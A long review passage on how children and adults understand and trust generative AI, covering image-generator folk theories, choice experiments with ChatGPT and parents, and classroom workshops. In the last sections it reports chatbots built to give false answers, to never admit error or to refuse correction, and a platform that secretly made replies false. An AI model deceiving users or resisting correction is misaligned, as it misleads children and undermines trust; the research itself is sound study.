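The adults in the Stable Diffusion interviews went further than the children in inferring a mind from the pictures. *How Do People Develop Folk Theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?* (Di Lodovico, Torrielli and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants held a wide range of theories, some specific to image generators, and ascribed various "mental states" to the model. Some participants based their theories on the pictures, while others started with a theory and reasoned from it to the pictures.

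Rapp and colleagues report that odd details led some participants to imagine a being that perceives the world in an alien way. One compared it to "an alien population," and another said the discordant objects in the picture of love seemed to belong to a parallel world. A third worried that a program that strayed from its instructions might be gaining independence. Some participants decided that the program was not very capable, while others credited it with superior reasoning and doubted their own judgment. Several revised their reading of a picture to fit its heat map, or found meanings in it that the process had not put there.

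The children in the portrait study, by contrast, hardly treated the generator as a person, although they did make excuses for it as they might for a friend. In Kosoy and colleagues' second group, the share who thought AI has feelings fell from 47% to 33% after the children had used the two programs, and the share who thought it can get upset fell from 60% to 33%. These changes are less impressive than they look, because some children did not answer afterwards, and several of the later percentages imply that only 12 or 13 answered. If 12 answered the question about getting upset, two children changing their minds could account for the fall.

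The adults and children did different tasks, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that adults are more inclined to see a mind in an image generator. The adults looked at finished pictures of abstract ideas, with puzzling heat maps, and never made a request. The children who made self-portraits had a lesson first, controlled part of the wording, and knew exactly what the subject looked like. Adults who had made self-portraits might have sounded much more like the ten-year-olds.

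### What each belief predicts

The table lists the errors people would make if they acted on these beliefs. The second column shows who expressed each belief in these studies, but the other group may hold it too. For example, the adults had little chance to voice the search theory because the researchers told them that a program had generated the pictures.

| Belief about the generator | Who expressed it | Likely over-trust | Likely under-trust |
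|---|---|---|---|
| It finds existing pictures | Children | Taking an invented scene as a record of a real event | Not asking for anything that nobody has photographed or drawn |
| It mixes what people have already made | Children and adults | Assuming that good data would make every picture accurate | Dismissing an original picture as a copy |
| It draws to order but may misunderstand | Children and adults | Blaming one's own wording for a fault in the program | Dropping a good idea because the first attempts failed |
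| It has a point of view of its own | Mostly adults | Reading an error as a message or a deliberate choice | Rejecting a usable picture because one odd detail seems sinister |

The last belief means that an error can mislead viewers as well as spoil a picture. One child in the portrait study got a picture with a chicken that nothing in the request accounted for. If a person had drawn a chicken in the foreground of a child's portrait, it would be reasonable to ask what it meant. A viewer who believes that the program intended the chicken could form a false belief about the program, or take the chicken as a comment on the child.

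Disappointment might also lead a child to reject the tool. Newman told the University of Washington's news service, UW News (2024), that children who know a video game well may decide they are smarter than a system that has no information about it. In one storybook session, two boys stopped using ChatGPT because it did not seem to understand their idea. They wrote the story themselves but kept using DALL·E 2 for the pictures. More often, the Seattle children gave up their idea and continued using the tool.

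Most of the children who made portraits also settled for the results. They asked for darker hair or less shine, and many concluded that the program worked fine. Zanardi and colleagues call this the "Good Enough Effect" and argue that an attractive picture ends questions about whom the generator represents badly. However, each child needed a portrait by the end of the lesson, so they had little room to reject the tool, whereas a child at home can close the program.

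### Telling generated pictures from photographs

A child who types a request into an image generator knows that the picture is generated, whatever the child believes about how the generator works. When a generated picture turns up in a video or a group chat, the child hasn't seen the request, so even a child who understands how generators work has to notice that the picture came from one.

*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, published in March 2026, contains the first published test of whether children can tell which content an AI produced. Thirty-seven American children, aged six to ten, learned that an AI called SmartBot and a person called Ms. Shelby could both write and make pictures. They then judged which of the two had produced each of 128 items, divided equally among short texts, objects, artworks and faces. Half the items came from each source,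 so guessing would score about 50%. The children were right 49% of the time, and 49 adults aged 18 to 34 who judged the same items were right 59% of the time.

Children who score near 50% overall may be making different mistakes. A child who guesses gets about half the items right, and so does a child who believes that a person made everything. The second child would accept every generated picture as real, while the first would also reject many genuine photographs.

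Children whose parents reported more use of technology at home did worse. The researchers take this as a sign that children who spend more time on devices are more susceptible, but their measure counted televisions and robot vacuum cleaners along with tablets, and 37 children are too few to separate device use from other differences between families. Evidence on other age groups is only starting to appear. *Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images*, which compares children with older adults, came out in June 2026.

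Scores also depend heavily on the pictures. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 adults judged portraits between August 2025 and January 2026 and were right 85.2% of the time. The generated portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, both newer than the generators behind the children's pictures. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult cases, and 165 users averaged 54%. The children's 49% was worse than young adults' score on the same set of items, but it can't be used to estimate how often pictures in general will fool children.

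Among the adults who judged portraits, accuracy fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade on phones and two on computers. Young adults may therefore be better at this than both children and older people, but confirming that would take a study that gives all three groups the same pictures. Even adults do little better than guessing on pictures like Pavão's. Teaching children to look for twisted hands or strange lettering will help less as generators improve, so children will need other evidence of where a picture came from, such as a label or a source they can check.

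## Whom children ask and whom they believe: controlled choice experiments

Researchers study whether children would rather ask a person or a device by offering both and recording which one the child picks. In an "ask" trial, the child picks a source before hearing any answer. In an "endorse" trial, the child hears both sources answer and then picks an answer. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment that used both kinds of trial with a robot and a person, one of whom had named familiar objects wrongly. The researchers also measured which of the two the children liked better, for example by asking whom they would tell a secret. These choices may differ, since a child might be curious to hear from the robot but doubt its answer and prefer to tell secrets to someone else.

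### ChatGPT or a parent

In September 2026, Kim Astor, Katja Kallin, Adam Ström and Gustaf Gredebäck published an experiment from Uppsala University in Sweden in which children chose between ChatGPT and their own mother or father. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. Earlier experiments mostly used older smart speakers, scripted exchanges and adults the child did not know.

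The participants were 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. The parent waited in a nearby room and spoke through a smartphone, while ChatGPT spoke through an iPad, so the child heard both only as voices. The researchers told ChatGPT the child's name and interests, and the child chatted with it for about five minutes before watching a short demonstration. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to give age-appropriate answers and ask no follow-up questions, while parents answered as they normally would.

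Each child then went through 21 questions, of which seven were factual, seven personal and seven social. Factual questions had answers that do not change, such as how far away the moon is. Personal questions were about the child, for example which word he or she had said first. Social questions required interpreting other people, for example what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. The child picked a source for each question, and only that source answered. The researchers muted the microphones between turns so that neither source could hear the child choose the other.

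Scores ran from −7 (always the parent) to 7 (always the AI). There were seven questions of each kind, so a score can be converted into an average number of choices.

| Kind of question | Score, age six | AI chosen, age six | Score, age eight | AI chosen, age eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2.23 | 4.6 of 7 | 2.09 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Social | 2.74 | 4.9 of 7 | 2.83 | 4.9 of 7 |
| Personal | −2.60 | 2.2 of 7 | −4.26 | 1.4 of 7 |

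The children's preference for the AI was moderate. Even on factual questions, they asked their parent a little over a third of the time. The researchers had predicted that children would prefer the AI for facts and the parent for personal matters, but made no prediction about the social questions. Children chose the AI slightly more often for social questions than for factual ones, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

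The social result is surprising because, in the earlier research that Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi review, children preferred technology for plain facts but not for personal, emotional or moral matters. One possible reason for the difference is that ChatGPT can discuss a social situation, which older devices did badly. Another is that the question about staring concerned an unnamed "someone," about whom a parent knows no more than anybody else. A child who wanted to know why a particular classmate had stared at her might have preferred to ask a parent who had met the classmate. A good answer to the staring question also depends on context, but the researchers had told ChatGPT not to ask for any.

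Astor and colleagues point out that such questions have no single verifiable answer. They suggest that children who often ask AI about people may also pick up its language for thoughts and feelings. That is plausible, but an experiment on which source children choose does not test it.

The researchers also list several limits. They used one AI system and a fairly homogeneous sample from one university city, and they tested the two age groups at different times. The children had more time to get used to the AI than to talking with their parent in this way, and the AI's novelty may have appealed to them. Children can question a parent every day, so they may have seen the session as a chance to question ChatGPT instead. The researchers did not ask the children why they chose as they did, so these explanations are untested.

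### Preferring a source that makes mistakes

Of the children, 82% said the AI could make mistakes. The figure was 94% among the eight-year-olds, which implies about 70% among the six-year-olds. Yet when the researchers asked who knew the most about things, 51% of the children said the AI, 23% said their parents and 26% said both knew the same amount. Only one of the eight-year-olds thought a parent knew more. Older children were more aware that the AI could make mistakes but rated it more highly relative to their parents, which Astor and colleagues call a "developmental paradox".

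It is less of a paradox if the children were comparing two fallible sources. One six-year-old told the researchers, "Everyone can make mistakes." If this child expects the AI to be right about space nine times in ten and a parent seven times in ten, the child should ask the AI, even knowing that both make mistakes. A warning that the AI can be wrong would change this choice only if it led the child to expect more mistakes from the AI than from the parent.

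The children did know that the AI had limited knowledge of them personally. One said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." The eight-year-olds asked the AI fewer personal questions than the six-year-olds did, but about as many factual ones. Knowing what the AI didn't know therefore seems to have affected the children's choices more than knowing that it could be wrong. This comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on two group averages and the groups took part at different times.

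On average, the older children also did not choose the AI for facts more often than the younger children did, although they showed higher regard for it when the researchers asked who knew more.

Some children may also misunderstand AI mistakes. When asked whether the AI could make mistakes, one six-year-old answered, "Yes, he just lied." The researchers note that this answer attributes an intention to the error. A child who thinks wrong answers are lies might look for signs of dishonesty, which would be little help in recognizing a false answer given in the friendly voice the researchers had selected.

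### The move towards devices by about age seven

The psychologist Lauren Girouard, who has also published as Girouard-Hallam, has run a series of studies comparing devices and people as sources of information, first with Judith Danovitch and later with Susan Gelman. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), Girouard and Gelman conclude that by age seven, children often prefer technology to peers, teachers and other adults for factual information, including science, current events and even predictions about the future.

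In one of the earlier studies, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) had 40 children aged four and five and 40 aged seven and eight listen to an unfamiliar voice assistant and a person answer several kinds of question. With age, the children trusted the assistant more for facts and the person more for personal information about the experimenter. *Phone a Friend or Ask Alexa?* (Streble, Gregg and colleagues, 2020), a student report from the same research group, describes younger children who favoured neither source for stable facts but tended to believe the device about personal facts. This looks like over-trust, because an unfamiliar device has no obvious way of knowing personal details about someone in the room.

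The programme's next studies were about search engines. In *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2025), 164 children aged seven to ten judged how well Google and a person could answer questions about past, present and future events, and then chose the better source. In a related conference paper, *Children's Judgments About Asking for Past, Present, and Future Information*, 80 children of the same ages chose Google for all three kinds of question. Older children thought Google was better able to answer questions about current events, and the person less able, than younger children did. This is sensible, since a search engine can find this morning's news and a person may not have heard it.

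Younger children can show the preference too. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, tested 310 American children aged four to six over Zoom. One source was the voice assistant each child said they knew best, chosen from Alexa, Siri and Google Home. The other was "a child like you" in the first experiment and a teacher in the second. Children said which source they would ask about questions such as how fish breathe, then heard an explanation from each. One source always gave a real explanation, such as "fish take in water through their gills". The other gave a circular one that restated the question, such as "fish breathe under water and do not live on land".

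Most of the children preferred to ask the device, and favoured its explanations, over both the teacher and the other child. When the teacher gave circular explanations, the children were evenly split over whether the teacher was good at explaining, but when the device gave them, most still said it was good. Haber and colleagues suggest that children check the quality of a person's explanations but may not always check a device's.

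The evidence for that suggestion is mixed. In the second experiment, more children favoured the device when its explanations were real than when they were circular, so they did not ignore quality altogether. The device also had an advantage in the comparison, because the children had picked the assistant they knew best, whereas the teacher was just a picture of someone who taught at their school. The endorse question was also about whether the child liked what the device or the person had said, and a four-year-old can like what Alexa says without considering whether it is true.

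Familiarity may also explain why these four-year-olds preferred the device while the younger children in Streble and colleagues' report did not. The age pattern differed too, since Haber and colleagues' six-year-olds leaned more towards the teacher than the four-year-olds did. Together, these findings suggest that a preference for the device is common by age seven but can start earlier.

Little of this research involved chatbots. *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* (Sneller and Girouard-Hallam, 2025) described a study of 216 children aged 7 to 14, but data collection had not started as of spring 2025. Google has traditionally led users to pages that people wrote, whereas a chatbot composes its own answer. A child who has learned to rely on Google for facts may extend that trust to a chatbot without noticing the difference.

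### Asking without believing

Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, let 30 children aged five and six choose between an Amazon Echo and a person as sources of information about obscure animals. The children preferred to ask the Echo but were no more likely to believe it than to believe the person, so preferring to ask a device need not mean believing it more. With so few children, though, the experiment could have missed a modest preference for the Echo's answers.

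Older children may also use a source without trusting it especially highly. For *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026) interviewed 131 fourth- and fifth-graders in the Buenos Aires area in 2022 and 2023, when few children of that age used chatbots. The children imagined having three hours to prepare each of two school presentations, one on how earthquakes form and one on "Blickets," an invented word. They could name any source they liked.

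The children chose what the researchers call platforms, mostly digital ones but also books, about 74% of the time. Those who chose platforms rated the trustworthiness of the answers at 5.1 out of 7 on average, while those who chose people rated it at 6.1. Platforms got higher ratings for how much they knew, at 5.5 compared with 5.1 for people. However, each child rated only the source they had chosen. A child who asks an aunt instead of Google may have an unusually well-informed aunt, so the ratings do not show that the average child trusts people more than Google. They do show that a source can be popular without being the most trusted. Among children who chose a platform but expected to learn little from it or not to enjoy it, about half explained their choice by mentioning the deadline or how easy the platform was to use.

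The conference paper on Google contains an even clearer case. Of the three kinds of question, the children were least likely to say that either source could answer those about the future, yet they most often picked Google as the better source for these. Many were evidently choosing between two sources that they doubted could answer. Someone who saw only their choices might conclude that children trust Google most about the future, which is close to the opposite of what they believed.

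### After a wrong answer

A preference for devices would do less harm if children quickly stopped relying on a device that was wrong. Di Dio and colleagues' hidden-doll guessing game, which children played with a robot or a person, also tested how children responded to their partner's errors. Once a child had learned to follow the partner's correct guesses, the partner began to guess wrong, and later guessed right again. Each phase ended after ten rounds, or sooner if the child followed the partner three times in a row or, in the middle phase, went against the partner three times in a row.

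The children treated the robot and the person alike in the later phases too. On a scale from 0 to 8, their willingness to follow was about 1.2 points lower after the errors than at the start. Children who understood that other people can hold false beliefs tended to follow either partner less. Di Dio and colleagues think these children realized the partner did not know where the doll was. The youngest children were the most willing to follow.

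Three- and four-year-olds in another study, reported in *Living in a digital ecology*, did react differently to people and machines. They trusted robots and voice assistants based on their past accuracy, but generally kept trusting people who had been wrong. That study used the classic selective-trust task. In Di Dio and colleagues' study, the partners were only guessing, which may be why the children gave the person no more leeway than the robot.

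A preschooler who stops listening to a machine that names things wrongly is being sensible, but giving up on a chatbot after one bad answer would be less sensible because its next answer may well be right. These experiments do not show whether young children would give up on a chatbot that quickly, or whether they would be as forgiving as they are with people if it sounded like a person.

### A thinking robot and a feeling robot

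Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi tested directly whether the kind of mind children see in a machine affects whom they believe. In three studies, they showed 287 American children aged six to nine pictures of robots that looked the same except for colour, and told them what each robot could do. The "Mind" robot could remember things, make choices and talk to others. The "Heart" robot could feel happy or sad, feel love, and tell nice from mean. The "Body" robot could feel hungry, tired, sick and in pain. A fourth robot could do none of the things a child can do.

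Children rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The table gives the average ratings from the second study, which was the more careful of the two rating studies because the experimenter also explained what each robot could not do and checked that the children understood.

| Robot | Like me | Nice | Smart | Want to learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 1.32 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 |
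| Heart | 1.46 | 2.45 | 1.51 | 1.62 |
| Body | 1.40 | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| None | 0.52 | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The children found the first three robots about equally similar to themselves, but thought the Heart robot was the nicest and the Mind robot the smartest. They also most wanted to learn from the Mind robot. Children began to make these distinctions between the ages of about seven and eight, and the differences grew with age, mainly because older children were less impressed by the other robots.

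In the third study, 48 children heard two robots give different invented names to an unfamiliar object and said which name they thought was right. Children aged about seven and a half and older believed the Mind robot over the Heart robot at least 63% of the time. Younger children showed no reliable preference. Children were no more likely to believe the Heart robot than the Body robot, so the Heart robot's reputation for niceness did not make its answers more believable.

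Another 48 children made a social choice. They imagined giving stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot's amount to match. They showed no preference between the Mind and Heart robots. This result gives no support to the idea that children would regard a robot with feelings as the expert on kindness, but it does not show that feelings are irrelevant to social trust. The children had little basis for choosing, because they did not know how much either robot had given. The task also tested whom they would copy rather than whose advice about a friend they would accept.

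### Does seeing a mind lead to over-trust?

People who worry about human-like chatbots often claim that children believe a machine too much because they think it has a mind. This is true only if thinking a machine has a mind makes children trust it more, and the extra trust leads them to accept wrong answers.

The changes with age go against a simple version of the claim that children trust a machine more when they see a mind in it. Girouard (2021), in *Is the Device Always Right?*, reported that four- and five-year-olds saw more human-like qualities in an unfamiliar voice assistant than seven- and eight-year-olds did, but the older group trusted it more about science and culture. The review *Honest machines?* describes a similar pattern in research on robots and digital assistants, where older children and adults see less agency and experience in machines than young children do, yet tend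 to over-trust them more as informants. However, older children also know more about what devices can do, and this could raise their trust enough to hide any effect of seeing a mind.

Comparing a robot with a person avoids that problem, because the same child judges both. In Di Dio and colleagues' study, the three- and five-year-olds thought the robot had about as much emotion and imagination as the person, while the nine-year-olds rated it lower than the person on every mental quality in the questionnaire. The nine-year-olds thus saw a bigger difference between the two minds, but they were not noticeably less willing to follow the robot, perhaps because the task was to guess and having a mind doesn't help much with guessing.

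The Mind and Heart robots provide the best test, because the researchers chose which qualities each robot had. Seeing a robot as capable of thought led older children to believe it more about names, but seeing it as capable of feeling did not. General resemblance to a person cannot explain this difference, because the children thought the two robots were about equally like themselves. Colombatto and colleagues found much the same difference in adults in their quiz.

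Believing the Mind robot was not over-trust, however, because a speaker who can remember things is more likely to know what an object is called, and neither robot had given an answer that the child could know to be wrong. It is also unclear whether seeing any kind of mind in a machine makes it more appealing to learn from. The robot without a mind scored lowest, but a robot that can do nothing a child can do also cannot know or explain anything.

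Seeing a mind in a device coincided most clearly with over-trust when children wanted personal information. The younger children in Girouard's study both saw the assistant as more human-like and trusted it for personal facts about the researcher. Thinking of a device as somebody who knows people could lead to this mistake. But four-year-olds are also worse at working out who is likely to know what, which could lead to the same mistake without any belief about minds.

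These experiments suggest that seven- and eight-year-olds believe a machine's factual answers mainly because it seems knowledgeable. Reminding them that the machine has no feelings would probably do little to change that. It might have more effect on how nice the machine seems, and so on whether children want its company, confide in it or take its advice about friends. The experiments tested whether children were willing to befriend a robot, but not whether they would take its advice.

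### What a choice between two sources leaves out

A forced choice can show which of two sources a child trusts more, and whether that changes with the topic or after an error. Like the selective-trust task, it cannot show how much the child would believe either source alone. Suppose one child expects ChatGPT to be right 95% of the time and a parent 90%, while another expects 40% and 30%. Both would choose ChatGPT every time. If ChatGPT were the only source, though, the first child would have reason to accept nearly all of its answers, and the second would have reason to doubt most of them. A warning that halved the first child's confidence in both sources would not change that child's choices.

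For the same reason, choosing the device is not in itself an error. ChatGPT can probably give the distance to the moon more accurately than many parents in Uppsala. Whether children trust it too much depends on what they do when its answer is wrong, which the Uppsala scores don't measure.

A test of trust in a single assistant would have to include wrong answers. It should also let children check those answers elsewhere, because outside the laboratory they can consult more than one source. In Buenos Aires, 73% of those who had chosen a platform said that if they got stuck they would try a different kind of approach, which could mean asking a person. In Uppsala, only the chosen source answered, so a child could not ask ChatGPT about the staring and then ask a parent whether its answer sounded right.

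## What children do when the system is wrong: workshops and classrooms

In a workshop, researchers can deliberately show children wrong answers and listen to their reactions. The numbers are less precise than those from choice experiments, because children talk, copy one another and change their minds partway through, but researchers also hear why a child believed an answer.

### Judging screenshots of ChatGPT

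*Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two workshops with 26 middle-school girls in the early days of ChatGPT, when only 10 of them had heard of it. The girls were attending science and technology programmes at an American university. Fourteen came to a 45-minute session on a Saturday, and 12 came to a 90-minute session in an after-school programme that had already covered some computing. The adults in charge had concerns about using ChatGPT live, so the researchers showed screenshots.

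Each girl marked five answers as correct or incorrect, or said she was unsure, and explained why. Two answers were right, for example that Ohio and Pennsylvania had never fought a war. The other three were wrong, and the table shows how many girls marked each of them correct.

| ChatGPT's wrong answer | Saturday group | After-school group |
|---|---|---|
| The product of 32,874 and 34,918, with working | 36% | 67% |
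| A list of seven papers on machine learning | 58% | 50% |
| Four steps for adding a line break to a Google Docs comment | 79% | 67% |

Across both groups, children judged wrong answers "correct" 59% of the time, and some of their other judgments were "unsure." The paper doesn't give these percentages for the two right answers, so the 59% measures only over-trust.

### Orderly layout and visible working

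The girls seemed to rely on two cues. Solyst and colleagues call the first "aesthetic legitimacy," meaning that an answer looks right because of how it is set out. One girl believed the Google Docs instructions because "it labels out the steps." Another believed the list of papers because it had dates and the titles seemed related.

The second cue is "perceived transparency," the impression that the system has shown how it reached its answer. One girl accepted the multiplication because ChatGPT "did the process of normal multiplication." But a language model generates its working the same way it generates everything else, and the working may have little to do with the answer.

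In the Saturday group, a few other girls noticed something odd in the same working and did the sum themselves. Others saw them and joined in, and most of the group marked the answer wrong. Hardly anyone in the after-school group tried the sum, although these girls had more experience of computing. Many assumed that a computer program could at least do what a calculator does. One said afterwards that she had thought there was "no chance it would get a math question wrong," so she saw no reason to check.

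Five girls accepted the multiplication in one group and eight in the other. Since the girls copied each other, one or two sceptics could have produced this difference. Still, it shows how showing the working can help a child who goes through the steps but mislead a child who takes the presence of steps as a sign that the answer is right.

Children also need a way to go through the steps. The girls could check a multiplication with a pencil, but they couldn't look up the papers. The Google Docs instructions would have taken a few seconds to try on a computer, but the test used screenshots, which may partly explain the high rate of acceptance for that answer.

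### From over-trust to disillusionment

At the start, the girls had struggled to think of drawbacks to ChatGPT. After the researchers revealed the answers, the girls came up with drawbacks quickly. One asked why anybody should trust it with medical questions if it "can't even do a multiplication problem."

Solyst and colleagues call this disillusionment, a term from research on adults who discover the limits of an algorithm and end up with a more realistic picture of it. That reading has some merit, because the girls' new worries were mostly about uses in which a mistake could kill someone, and users should demand more accuracy there.

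But it is risky to judge a chatbot's medical ability by its arithmetic. Early language models were bad at long multiplication for reasons that had little to do with how well they answered questions about measles. The game also didn't reflect ChatGPT's usual accuracy, because the researchers had picked five answers, three of them wrong. A girl who took the game as typical would expect ChatGPT to be wrong more often than right, and would reject a lot of good help.

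The girls may not have been deeply disillusioned, either. Soon after the discussion, the after-school group wrote down problems they would like generative AI to solve, and their ideas included world hunger, therapy and cancer. Solyst and colleagues interpret this as hope for future systems, which is consistent with doubting the present one. The researchers did not give the girls a second set of right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether they had become better judges or only more suspicious.

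Broader claims about teaching have the same gap. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that learning about AI should recalibrate trust rather than raise it. It cites a study in which general digital literacy increased people's trust in medical AI while knowledge of AI reduced it, a result the study calls informed skepticism. The paper recommends bringing users into a "calibrated middle range," where they can tell when a system is likely to succeed, but a moderate level of trust does not guarantee that ability.

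### Solving the puzzle first

A child who already knows the right answer is much harder to mislead. Aayushi Dangol, who led the study of fifth-graders' hopes and fears, helped build a game on this principle. *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the game with 21 children aged 6 to 11 at a summer camp run by a University of Washington design group.

The game, AI Puzzlers, contains 12 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection made to test machine reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids labelled "before" and "after." The player must work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the tallest bar blue and the shortest red.

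The children played in small groups, each with two adults, over two 90-minute sessions. In the first session, they solved puzzles and predicted whether AI could solve them too. Then they pressed one button to get an answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, and another to get an explanation. In the second session, they typed hints to help the model.

One group found its puzzle easy and expected the AI to find it easy too. A six-year-old the researchers call Mara said "AI kind of knows everything." When the wrong grid appeared, the group burst out laughing. Even children who could not yet read fluently saw the mistake, because the grid looked different from theirs.

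The explanations were a tougher test, because they showed the kind of working that had persuaded many of the girls in Solyst and colleagues' workshops. Hana, aged eight, pointed at an explanation and then at the grid, and said that one had nothing to do with the other. "It's like someone who is not listening," she added. Ten-year-old Finn decided that another explanation was right and that the AI had carried it out badly, until eleven-year-old Noa noticed that it contradicted itself about the colour of the corners. Finn had solved the puzzle, so he knew the AI's answer was wrong, but he still accepted a tidy explanation without questioning it.

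Some of the children also learned about the system by asking again. When a second attempt came closer than the first, Finn suggested that the AI was learning, and his group predicted a better third attempt, but the third was worse. Juno, aged seven, pressed the button repeatedly and saw a different grid each time, which led Hana to remark that "AI just keeps guessing." Her remark fairly describes a program that picks among likely continuations on every run. Children can also use repeated questions as a check at home, because if two answers to a factual question conflict, at least one is wrong, although matching answers can both be wrong too.

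Juno called the AI "stupid," and nine-year-old Ivy told it to look at the examples and "think like a human being." But the contest was less even than it looked. The children saw coloured grids, while the software converted each grid into rows of numbers and sent only those to GPT-4o.

The children's hints became more exact during the second session. Ivy's group first asked for a pattern of grey and another colour. They added that the colours should alternate, then that the background should be white, and finally listed every colour they wanted. The program came close and then went wrong again, and Ivy said, "I am so done with you, AI." Dangol and colleagues report that children gave more sophisticated accounts of the AI's reasoning while helping it than while watching it fail. Helping may well teach children more, but they always did it second, so their practice in the first session could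 also explain the difference.

### Puzzles that AI can now solve

The leading models now rarely fail such puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the organization that runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original family of puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a model released in July failed at most five of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Children at an earlier event rated the difficulty of the 12 puzzles in AI Puzzlers at 2.4 out of 5 on average, so a top model would very probably solve them all.

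Harder puzzles would not keep the game working for long. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. As recently as September 2025, in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It*, Dangol still presented the original puzzles as a challenge for generative AI.

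Mara's group had expected the AI to solve an easy puzzle, and today they would be right. A child who left the camp believing that AI cannot recognize patterns learned something that is no longer true, and might now turn down good help because of it. Learning to work out an answer first and then compare it with the AI's remains useful as the models improve. But the child has to be able to work out the answer, and children who turn to a chatbot often can't.

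Teachers who want a model that makes mistakes regularly can choose a weaker one. Some recent models still do badly on the original puzzles. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, for example, scored only 22.7% in October 2026. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) describes a semester-long course for older students based on this idea. Students had to think first and consult the model afterwards. One came to treat AI as "something to question and verify." Another trusted it to improve a draft, but never to write the first version. The course required these habits, so the students' accounts are limited evidence of whether they kept them afterwards.

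### Planted errors and home-made chatbots

Researchers can also guarantee mistakes by planting them, as Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) did in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*. In their study, 115 learners built 119 chatbots on a platform called LUMI. The learners wrote a purpose, a personality and rules for each chatbot and set four sliders to low, medium or high, which the researchers scored as 1, 2 and 3.

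The confidence slider changed how sure the chatbot sounded, from "I'm not sure, but..." to "The answer is...". The transparency slider controlled how readily it explained its limits and sources. The other two set how formal it was and how firmly it stuck to an answer when the user disagreed.

| Group | Programme | Chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 children aged 7–9 | Daily lessons over three weeks in a summer school, with a version built around toys and speech | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
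| 24 children aged 10–13 | Six sessions at a two-day camp | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 15 teenagers aged 14–18 | Five online sessions over six weeks | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The two younger groups made their chatbots sound more confident, while the teenagers made theirs more open about their limits. The several joke chatbots built by the middle group do not explain the difference. Among chatbots meant for schoolwork, the middle group's average confidence was still 2.69, compared with 2.13 for the teenagers.

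The pattern is only suggestive evidence that children grow out of equating certainty with reliability, because the groups differed in almost everything besides age, including the lessons, the length of the programme and the screen in front of them. UROP Symposium's *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, an unfinished student project with 149 responses so far, finds that older children are better at spotting an informant's mistake. However, the mistake in that test was grammatical, and schooling alone might help a child to notice it.

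LUMI secretly added errors to its chatbot's replies. A second model graded each child's instructions for clarity, detail and consistency. If any grade was low, the platform rewrote the chatbot's reply to be false but still fluent, and it kept doing this until the instructions improved. This gave all the children errors to find, but it may also have given them a wrong idea of what causes a chatbot's errors.

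One middle-schooler, for example, added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information. The child reported that this "helped a lot," because the reasoning shown beside the answer now mentioned double-checking. But that didn't prove the program had checked anything. The extra rule may also have raised the grade for the child's instructions, in which case the platform stopped planting errors. A child who has used LUMI might then blame an ordinary chatbot's false answers on the wording of the request, just as the children with poor portraits blamed themselves.

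In a different test, a high-school student set a chatbot's confidence and firmness to high, and it refused to be corrected. With both at medium, it accepted the correction, and the student preferred this version. However, a chatbot that accepts corrections when the user is right may also accept them when the user is wrong, and the student described trying only the first case.

The youngest children seldom went back to the settings. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at this group, who had each turned a favourite toy into a talking character. When a toy said something that did not fit, the children usually corrected it in conversation, carried on regardless or tested it again. Correcting a toy in conversation does not change its saved instructions, so the same problem can come back the next day.

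### Trustworthy because it does its job

Of the 34 hobby chatbots the middle-schoolers built, five gave wrong answers by design and another five talked nonsense or went off topic. One child instructed a chatbot never to admit it was wrong. Another made two chatbots, one designed to give false answers, and called both "pretty trustworthy" because "they both do what they're meant to do."

The remark makes sense if "trustworthy" means that a system behaves as its maker intended, even if every sentence it produces is false. In the same way, if you set your alarm clock ten minutes fast, you can rely on it to be ten minutes fast. The child knew what the chatbot was for and was in no danger of believing it, but a classmate who came across it without an explanation might have been.

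These children also did not necessarily confuse a confident tone with accuracy. One child turned up the confidence of a chatbot that was supposed to be wrong, because it had to sound sure of itself. The same child chose a medium setting for a study helper so that it would accept correction. Ozturk and colleagues acknowledge that children may treat the slider as a style setting. That would explain how children who had just learned that chatbots make things up could still build very confident ones.

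This use of the word makes questionnaires about trust hard to interpret. A child who says a chatbot is trustworthy may not believe anything it says. Asking the child whether a particular answer is true avoids this ambiguity.

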